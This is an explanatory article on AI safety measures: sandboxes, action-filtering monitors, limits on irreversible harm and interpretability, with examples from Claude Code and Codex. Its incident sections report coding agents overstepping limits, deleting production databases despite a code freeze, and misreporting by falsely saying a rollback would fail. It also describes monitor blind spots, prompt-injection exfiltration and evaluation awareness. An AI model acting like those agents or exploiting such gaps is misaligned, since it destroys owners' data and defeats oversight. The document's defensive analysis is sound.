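# Sandboxing, behavioural monitoring and limits on irreversible harm as AI safety measures alongside interpretability

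## The three measures, interpretability, and why they are combined

Sandboxing, behavioural monitoring and limits on irreversible actions are three kinds of safety measure for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Sandboxing restricts where a system can act. Behavioural monitoring means watching what it does in tests and in everyday use. Limits on irreversible actions prevent or delay steps that cannot be undone. A developer can apply all three without understanding how the system works internally. Interpretability is the attempt to understand this by studying the computation inside an AI model, and developers use it together with the other three.

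The measures matter most for agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps, for example to run commands or call web services. An agent's bad command runs without a person having to act on it, as someone would have to with a chatbot's bad advice.

### The measures in one example

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to tidy its customer database by merging duplicate records and removing unused tables. The agent inspects the database, then repeatedly writes a command, runs it and uses the result to pick the next step, possibly for hours. It is about to delete a table that looks abandoned but that the finance team opens once a year for the tax return.

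A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can use. If the company puts the agent in a sandbox with a copy of the database and no route to the real one, deleting the tax table does not affect the real data. A related rule, least privilege, means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Merging customer records, for example, does not require access to payroll. But the company wants its real database tidied, so at some point it has to let the agent's changes through, and a sandbox does not protect against a bad action that the company has permitted.

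In behavioural monitoring, the company judges the agent by its inputs, outputs, actions and chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The monitor can be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model. A blocking monitor judges each action before it runs and can stop it, so it could hold the delete command until someone in finance has reviewed it. An offline monitor checks the records later and might report the deletion the next morning.

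A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Making a monitor stricter usually lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate. If the agent runs 2,000 harmless commands a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 20 needless interruptions a day, which may lead staff to start approving everything.

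The company can also watch the agent work on mock databases under many conditions before trusting it. Those tests are informative only if the agent acts the same way outside them. It may not if it recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

An action is irreversible if its effects cannot be undone with an acceptable amount of money and effort, such as deleting the only copy of data or publishing a message. Whether an action is irreversible depends as much on the surroundings as on the command. Deleting the tax table would be a disaster for a company with no backup, but only a nuisance if the company has a working backup that the agent cannot touch. The company could also delay every deletion by seven days. These protections work regardless of why the agent deleted the table. They do little against a leak, because reading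 customer records changes nothing in the database and sending them to an outsider is permanent.

Interpretability covers methods that read or alter a model's internal computation to explain or predict its behaviour. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that researchers can see every number in a neural network but do not know what the numbers mean. These numbers include billions of parameters, which the network combines with a prompt through simple arithmetic, and the intermediate results of that arithmetic, called activations.

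An activation probe is a simple tool: a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Methods like this that use a model's internals are called white-box, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. If the agent writes "table unused, removing" in its log, a black-box monitor can check that claim against the access records. A white-box method might also detect signs that the agent had represented the yearly tax return internally and deleted the table anyway.

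### How far interpretability can be trusted

Some people put interpretability above the other measures because an agent that was trying to deceive the company would write a reassuring log entry. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared behavioural checks for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may teach you something, but they are unreliable. Amodei hoped for something closer to a medical scan, with a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie or to seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

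Nanda argued in May 2025 that interpretability will probably not provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, though he had once believed it was the realistic way to get them. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thought black-box methods would also fall short of that standard, but he objected that people applied a strict test to behavioural evidence and not to interpretability.

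Part of his case is that the tools make errors. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which is called superposition. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the mixture into "features", but these leave some of the computation unexplained, and researchers can misread them. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3%.

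Nanda's next difficulty is the lack of ground truth. Nobody has a record of what a language model is computing against which to check an explanation, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures of whether the explanation is right. Someone testing a spam filter, by contrast, can compare its output with the labels people have given the same emails.

This makes it very hard to prove that deception is absent. Suppose the company initially puts the chance that its database agent is deceptive at 10%, and runs a check that never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 3% if the check catches 70% of deceptive models, but only to about 8% if it catches 20%. To measure the check's detection rate, the company would need models that it already knew to be deceptive and that resembled its own. A positive finding is much more useful, because investigators can then look for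 confirmation by other means. Nanda was therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, than about using it to rule misalignment out.

He also worried about scale, about the many messy special-case rules that networks seem to learn, and about models that might come to arrange their computations so that the tools fail. He hedged the claim because it is a forecast about research, and he did not feel able to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

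One possible answer to the problem of absence is to rebuild a model from the parts that researchers understand and discard the rest, along with any deception it contains. That would require a far more complete account of a model than anyone has produced, and the rebuilt version could still carry over information that nobody had labelled. A better reply, and I think the hardest for a sceptic to dismiss, is that developers work hard on how a model sounds, so it could learn to write like a friendly assistant well before its internal computation changes to match. In that case, the internals would be more reliable evidence than the writing.

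Events in 2026 strengthened that reply. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If agents write down less of their reasoning, a monitor that reads it will catch less, and Lindsey concludes that white-box monitoring has become more urgent. That conclusion follows, but it isn't evidence that white-box monitoring works. Nanda had anticipated the danger, telling Wiblin that the ability to read a model's reasoning in English was "so convenient" and also "very fragile".

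There is some evidence that white-box methods can find things that a model's behaviour does not show. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A close match suggests that the description carried real information. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this, so a reader of the transcripts would have missed it. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, Nanda's point about ground truth still applies, and the researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods.

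Nanda and Amodei have both since moved towards practical uses of interpretability within a wider set of measures, though neither has reversed position. By December 2025 Nanda's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he was disappointed with the progress of that work and noted that most existing techniques struggle with large models, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought. The team now starts with the simplest method, which may be a probe or reading what the model wrote. Nanda had already said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was "a big convert to probes".

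Amodei still regards looking inside models as essential. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) compared it to opening a watch that ticks normally to find the worn part that will stop it next month. It presented interpretability as one of several independent ways to achieve safety, alongside better training and monitoring of models in live use. By the autumn Amodei also wanted more time, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower growth in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) said that keeping control of a model depends on careful training, how well people can look inside it, and developers' willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong.

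The two still disagree about how good interpretability could eventually become. This matters little in practice to a company deploying an agent today, because neither supports relying on interpretability alone.

### Two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to organise such a combination. It considers systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and proposes two lines of defence against misalignment.

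The first line of defence is to make the model itself safe. Developers get better at judging its work, using AI systems to help where people cannot keep up, and train the model on those judgements. They also look for situations where the model needs this guidance, so that its good behaviour carries over to new situations. In the database example, the aim is an agent that asks the finance team before deleting anything.

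The second line of defence limits the harm if the first fails. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who has a valid login and may be working against the company. Researchers often call this approach AI control. Its main tools are monitoring and access control, which includes the restrictions a sandbox enforces. Backups and delayed deletion also belong here because they limit harm whatever the agent's aims are. If an agent tried to destroy the tax records, it would lack permission, or the company could restore them.

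Shah and colleagues class interpretability as an enabler that strengthens other measures, rather than as part of either line of defence. Researchers can use it to study what training has done to a model, which supports the first line, and a probe on a running agent supports the second. The second line is still needed because interpretability cannot restrain an agent. Even if a perfect scan showed that an agent was deceptive, somebody would have to restrict it or switch it off to stop it from deleting a database table.

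The second line of defence also helps when there is no deception to find. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which it does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. The agent in the example is most likely making a mistake, because it does not know that anyone needs the table. A search of its activations for deception would correctly find none, and the agent would still delete the table. A backup would make the table recoverable whether the deletion came from misalignment or a mistake.

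The two lines of defence can interfere with each other. A developer who has a good monitor may be tempted to train the model against it, rewarding the model whenever the monitor flags nothing. Shah and colleagues warn that this could lead the model to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. The training would then make the model look better while making the monitor less effective.

### The arithmetic of layers

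How much a second safeguard adds depends on how its failures relate to those of the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful acts, and their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Of every 1,000 harmful acts, the first monitor misses 100 and the second misses 10 of those, so 1% get past both.

Now suppose that 5% of harmful acts defeat both monitors for a shared reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Perhaps both monitors read the same log, and the log omits commands that the agent runs from inside a script. Each monitor still misses 10% overall. Half of those misses come from the shared fault, and the other half fall among the remaining 95% of acts, where each monitor's miss rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. If the misses in that remainder are independent,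 the share of acts that get past both monitors is:

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

So both monitors miss about 5.3% of harmful acts, more than five times the rate if their misses were independent. The shared fault causes nearly all of these joint misses. Someone who tested each monitor separately would find the same 10% miss rate in both situations and could not tell which one they were in.

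A third layer shows why the reasons for failure matter. The company could buy another monitor that reads the same log and also misses 10% of harmful acts. Or it could add a much cruder check that misses half of them, but whose misses are unrelated to the log or to the other two layers' errors.

| Layers in place | Harmful acts that pass every layer |
|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% |
| Two monitors, independent misses | 1% |
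| Two monitors with a 5% shared fault | 5.3% |
| The same two, plus a third monitor with the same fault | 5.0% |
| The same two, plus an unrelated check that misses half | 2.6% |

The crude check helps much more than the third monitor, even though the third monitor is far more accurate on its own. The third monitor adds little because nearly all the acts that reach it are ones it cannot detect. For the same reason, however much the company improved all three monitors, it could not get below 5% without repairing the log.

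This arithmetic supports Nanda's case for keeping interpretability in the portfolio despite its errors. A probe reads activations, so it may catch an act that leaves nothing suspicious in the text. But it can share faults with a text monitor, for instance if engineers trained both on the same narrow set of examples. Using a different AI model as the second monitor doesn't guarantee different faults either. Amodei, discussing whether AI systems could keep one another in check, points out that AI companies share training and alignment techniques, which may fail in a correlated way.

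The percentages also assume that harmful acts occur in the same mix as in the tests. This may be roughly true for an agent that makes mistakes. But an agent that is trying to avoid detection, and has learned which acts go unseen, would choose only those acts, and the 5% shared fault would let all of them through. A sandbox is useful here because it does not have to recognise a harmful act. If there is no connection to the live database, a command to change it fails however well it is disguised.

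The percentages also do not measure how much harm a miss does. Letting through 1% of bad edits may be acceptable when staff can reverse them the next day, but it is a poor rate when the edit deletes the only copy of the company's tax records. A backup does not change the miss rate, but it reduces the harm from each miss, provided that the agent cannot delete the backup with the same credentials.

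A company can check whether two monitors share faults by running both on the same set of harmful acts and counting the acts that both miss. If each monitor misses 100 of 1,000 test acts and their misses are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same acts. If both miss 53, multiplying the two miss rates would have underestimated the joint misses by a factor of about five, and the engineers should read those 53 cases to find out what they have in common.

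## A sandbox and an action filter in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's own computer, where it reads and edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It has a sandbox for those commands and, since 2026, a blocking monitor called auto mode. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar sandbox and monitor.

### What happens to one command

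Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a charting library to a project. The agent proposes a command that downloads the library and runs its installation script, which neither the developer nor the agent has read.

Claude Code first compares the command with permission rules that the developer or an employer has written. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule prompts the developer to approve it, and an allow rule usually lets it through. If no rule matches, the next step depends on the mode. In manual mode, the developer must approve most commands. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, most reading and most edits inside the project folder go ahead, and nearly everything else goes to a classifier.

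If the developer has switched on the sandbox, it limits what even an approved command can access. The sandbox uses operating system features, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. By default, a command can read almost the whole computer but can change files only in the project folder. According to Anthropic's sandboxing guide, the limits also apply to every program the command starts, so the installation script cannot escape them by launching another program.

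The command has no direct internet connection either. Its traffic must pass through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks the requested site's name against a list of allowed sites. A request for a new site prompts the user for approval, or fails if the employer has chosen that setting. In auto mode, the agent instead lists the sites it needs along with the command, and if the classifier approves them, only that command can reach them.

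When the sandbox blocks something, the command fails, the developer gets a notification, and the agent can try to work out why. The agent may propose running the command again outside the sandbox, which requires going back through the permission step, and an administrator can disable this option. When the classifier refuses a command, the command never starts. The agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule the command broke, and an instruction to look for a safer route rather than a way around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets prompts again.

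The sandbox has gaps that a developer could easily overlook. It covers shell commands, but Claude Code's own file-editing tools run outside it, and only the permission rules restrict them. If the required software is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands unsandboxed. An organisation that requires the sandbox has to change that setting.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

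In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in a file, web page or tool result take over an agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the October 2025 post that introduced the sandbox, explains why neither kind of limit would be enough against such an attack alone.

If the charting library is malicious and Claude Code limits only which files a command can change, the installation script can still read the developer's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines) and send them to a stranger. If Claude Code limits only network access, the script can alter a system file that a program outside the sandbox later runs, and that program can connect to the internet.

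By default, a command can read nearly every file on the computer, so the network proxy is the main safeguard against commands sending those files elsewhere. A developer can also block commands from reading the rest of the home folder, which seems worth some inconvenience on a laptop full of customer data.

### How much software the program shares with the host

In every sandbox, the confined program and the host computer depend on some of the same software, and a bug in that software can let the program escape. The most important shared software is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls to request files, memory and network connections from the kernel.

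With process-level limits such as bubblewrap and Seatbelt, the program uses the host's kernel, which rejects some of its requests. A container gives a program its own view of files and running processes, but it also uses the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that on a server with many containers, a kernel bug that affects one affects them all. Operators cannot simply block most system calls, because that would break ordinary software. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) note in *Firecracker* that a trivial Linux program needs only 15 different system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. *SideKernel* (2026) leaves open whether Seatbelt is stronger or weaker than a container, which depends on the attacker one has in mind.

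gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is itself an ordinary program, running in what engineers call user space. It intercepts the confined program's system calls, handles much of the work itself and asks far less of the host's kernel.

Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, gives each program a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Its designers assume that the program may take over that guest kernel. The next barrier is the virtual machine monitor, the software that emulates the machine's hardware. Firecracker's monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a widely used alternative. Part of the host's kernel is still exposed, because Firecracker relies on KVM, a Linux component of about 120,000 lines that runs virtual machines.

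So the program shares most with the host under process-level limits and containers, less under gVisor, and least under Firecracker. Stronger barriers generally use more time or memory, but published measurements vary. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a process-level sandbox for agent commands and timed it against Docker, the best-known container software, on one workstation. They also ran Redis, an in-memory database, under both. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports gVisor's overhead in a healthcare deployment of AI agents.

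| Isolation | What the program shares with the host | Start-up | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level limits (Sandlock) | The host's kernel, with some requests blocked | About 6 ms (Wang and Zheng) | No measurable loss of Redis throughput |
| Container (Docker) | The host's kernel, with some requests blocked | About 44 times as long, or roughly 260 ms (Wang and Zheng) | Redis at about 76% of normal throughput |
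| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A smaller part of the host's kernel | About 200 ms, a comparison figure and not a measurement (Wang and Zheng) | 2–5 ms per new connection, 20–40% on sequential file reads (*Caging the Agents*) |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | KVM and a small monitor, beneath a separate kernel | Under 125 ms (Agache and colleagues) | Under 5 MB of memory per machine |

The table's startup times for Firecracker and Docker measure different things, so they don't show that Firecracker starts faster. Agache and colleagues timed the boot of a stripped-down kernel to the first line of application code, while Docker's figure includes preparing a file system and other parts of the environment. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandboxes that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to train agents, reports that its Firecracker machines start more slowly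 than its containers and use more memory.

The delay matters more when new sandboxes start often. An agent that runs 30 short commands a minute, each in a fresh Docker container, would spend about eight seconds of every minute on start-up, compared with about a fifth of a second using Sandlock. Keeping one container open for the whole session avoids most of this delay, but a command can then tamper with files that later commands use. *Caging the Agents* calls gVisor's network delay negligible because the model takes 500 to 3,000 ms to respond. That is reasonable for an agent that mostly waits for its model, but less so for one that compiles large programs, because slower file reads add up.

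Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* shows one company using three of these designs. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses process-level limits. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code in a full virtual machine because Anthropic does not expect its users to be able to judge shell commands. In all of these products, the standard isolation software held up, and the failures came from parts that Anthropic had written itself, including a network proxy. When a company chooses a sandbox, the connections it allows between the sandbox and the outside may therefore deserve more attention than the strength of the isolation.

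The virtual machine made the sandbox stronger but weakened another layer of protection. The security software that companies run on staff computers to spot suspicious activity could not monitor what happened inside Cowork's virtual machine. As a remedy, Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which gives them offline rather than live monitoring.

### Approval fatigue

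Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve many prompts. Sandboxing reduces it by reducing the number of prompts, which fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The remaining prompts should also be more worth reading, since they tend to concern commands that need something outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands are harmless and should go ahead, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests, which is stronger evidence of carelessness. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts.

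The August post also reports an experiment that measured vigilance directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

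Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue may explain the decline, but it doesn't explain why people who had seen few prompts refused so few commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A developer guarding a live system would presumably read the prompts more carefully, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

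### How auto mode judges an action

Auto mode gives the approval decision to a second AI model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by November 2026 usually Claude Sonnet 5. In the original design, this classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the one it has to judge. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote and all the results from its tools.

The agent cannot argue the classifier into an approval because the classifier doesn't see the agent's prose. It doesn't see tool results either, so hostile instructions on a web page do not reach it directly. A separate scanner checks those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like a prompt injection. When Anthropic left the extra text in, the classifier did worse on its tests.

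The drawback is that the classifier cannot check where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since restored some context by giving the classifier the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard unsaved changes, a note of whether there are any.

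The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. Flagged actions go to the second, where the same model receives the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for both stages on three sets of actions. One of these, the "overeager" set, contains cases where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by deleting shared copies of code after a vague request to clean up.

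| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Of every 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage flags 850 and the second clears all but 40. The second stage also clears some dangerous actions, which makes the miss rate on overeager actions about two and a half times as high. For a coding agent that runs 2,000 harmless commands a day, Anthropic's choice to use both stages means about eight wrongful blocks a day, compared with 170 from the first stage alone. A wrongful block is also less disruptive than a needless prompt, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed and nobody has to stop work.

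The 17% miss rate is the figure to worry about. It is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The sample may also make the classifier look better than it is, because Anthropic drew it from actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards, which leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

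Outside researchers got much worse results on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and examined the 253 actions that followed. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority, or 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that reached it. Auto mode lets some kinds of action through without a check, and these figures imply that 51 of the 115 misses got through this way, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

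Auto mode is weakest when instructions are vague, so the 81% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work, but it is a good reason to name the files, branches or jobs that the agent may touch. At the other extreme, *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction came in the user's own message. This is largely intended, since auto mode exists to carry out what users ask for, but it gives little protection to a user who is mistaken or has been deceived.

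In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which an employee was tricked into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent credentials to an outside address. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic could reliably stop such an attack. The prompt came from the user, so a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic has since instructed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even when the user asks for it.

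Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared a set of synthetic attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic used them to strengthen it. Apollo then retested the classifier on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

Auto mode also adds delay and expense. Before a command can run, Claude Code must send part of the session to a model and wait for the answer. Reading and most project edits skip this step, so the delay mainly affects shell commands and network use. The second stage can reuse most of the processing from the first, so it costs less than a fresh check. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the classifier's work in Claude Code, but it still counts towards usage for enterprise and API customers.

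### The same two layers in Codex

By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit those in its workspace and run local commands there, with no network access unless the user grants it. The agent has to ask before going beyond these limits, which Codex enforces on Linux and macOS with the same operating-system features as Claude Code.

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced a second agent that can answer Codex's approval requests in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The second agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask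 the user.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself, so it could check where job "abc123" came from. This access could also expose it to text from hostile web pages. Anthropic made the opposite choice, giving its reviewer less information to reduce that exposure.

Trębacz and colleagues report that, on synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions resulting from prompt injection in three serious categories. The second figure falls to 90.2% when deletion and data tampering are included. The reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but these rates don't show which product is better, because OpenAI wrote its test cases and Anthropic collected real ones.

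The August post includes a direct comparison, which Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. None of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models running auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review. The test compares the models much more than the filters, because without the filters the success rate was already 0.09% on average for the Claude models, against 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to catch, while OpenAI's reviewer cut the success rate by more than two thirds.

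### Harm within permitted access

As in the database example, a sandbox does not stop a bad action that its owner has permitted. An agent that may merge customer records can merge the wrong ones, because correct and incorrect merges need the same access.

The problem is clearest with lists of allowed sites. In one case that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, files left Claude Cowork's sandbox through a site the product needed to work, even though the sandbox had enforced its rules correctly. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, and now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that covers everything a program can do at that site. A developer who allows a code-hosting site so that the agent can download libraries has usually allowed uploads too. Claude Code's standard proxy would not distinguish uploads from downloads, because it checks the site's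 name and does not read encrypted traffic.

Developers can narrow the access they grant an agent. Anthropic changed Cowork's proxy so that requests to Anthropic's service must carry the credential for that session. The cloud version of Claude Code sends code changes through a proxy that accepts them only for the branch the user has chosen, and it keeps the user's real login outside the sandbox. OpenAI says that when it uses Codex internally, the agent can reach expected sites, cannot reach certain others and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Each of these measures reduces what an agent can damage, but a change sent to the right branch with the right credential can still contain a serious bug. Finding it takes a test, a reviewer or a monitor that examines the content.

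An action filter can supply some of that judgement, but only for the actions that reach it. In Codex, actions that the sandbox already permits run without extra review, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. A harmful act inside the workspace therefore goes through every time, however accurate the reviewer is, because the reviewer never checks it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could exploit this, and recommend other monitoring alongside the reviewer, including of the chain of thought.

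Auto mode has a similar gap. It does not check most edits inside the project folder, which Anthropic accepts because developers can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. But version control can restore only work the developer has already saved to it, so it cannot recover newer work that the agent overwrites.

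## Deleted production databases and protection against actions that cannot be undone

A company can keep old versions of its code cheaply, but its live database changes with every sale and usually sits on a hosting provider's servers. Whether a deleted database can be restored depends on what the company and the provider set up beforehand. Coding agents deleted live databases in two well-documented cases, on the platform Replit in July 2025 and at the company PocketOS in April 2026. Both times, the data was recovered from copies that the owners had believed were gone.

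### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database, the live one its customers depend on, with the hosting company Railway. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided on its own that deletion was a step towards fixing it. It found a Railway access token on the user's machine and sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The request was to delete a volume (a unit of disk storage) that held the production database.

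An access token is a stored credential that works like a password for programs. Railway issues tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a customer can narrow a project token to a single environment such as staging. This token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option granted too much access.

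Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume in its web dashboard, but a deletion through its API took effect at once. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated.

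The PocketOS backups seemed to disappear along with the data. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data and that the newest copy elsewhere was three months old. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site, in case a data centre fails.

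The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page puts the deletion on 24 April, while OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the date 27 April. The earlier date is more reliable because the OECD's monitor is based on news reports, which followed Crane's post, and Crane wrote that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon.

The accounts also conflict on what PocketOS lost. The OECD's entry describes significant data loss, which was the situation when Crane wrote. Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports the recovery, after earlier indications that Railway could not restore anything. The lasting damage was therefore the interruption to business. Computing's *AI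 coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. That is probably a minimum, because it matches the period Crane's post covers, and Crane still had no answer about recovery when that period ended.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing without permission. The agent ran a command against the production database anyway and erased records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, would not work, but it worked when he tried it.

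Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the conversation. It did not change the agent's permissions, so it depended entirely on the agent following it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them.

Both owners received false reports that their data could not be recovered, Lemkin from the agent and Crane from Railway's dashboard and first replies. Anyone whose database has been deleted by an agent should contact the provider and try to restore the data before rebuilding anything, and should avoid letting the agent attempt repairs in the meantime. Abdelwahab notes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and can make matters worse.

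### The safeguard that would have mattered most

The 48-hour delay would have been the best single safeguard for PocketOS, if it had applied to deletions made through the API and covered the backups as well as the volume. Crane could then have cancelled the deletion within minutes and lost nothing. A staging-only token would have blocked this request, but it would not have helped recover data after a mistaken deletion that it allowed.

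Replit already had the safeguard Lemkin needed to recover his data, a saved state to return to, but he did not know that it worked. Delaying the deletion of volumes would not have helped, because the agent erased records inside a running database and did not delete the volume itself. Separate development and production databases would have prevented the loss, because the agent could have erased only test data.

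If a company could have only one protection against both kinds of accident, it should choose a recent backup that the agent's credentials cannot delete. With daily backups, it might lose up to a day of bookings, which is worse than cancelling a deletion but far better than restoring a three-month-old backup.

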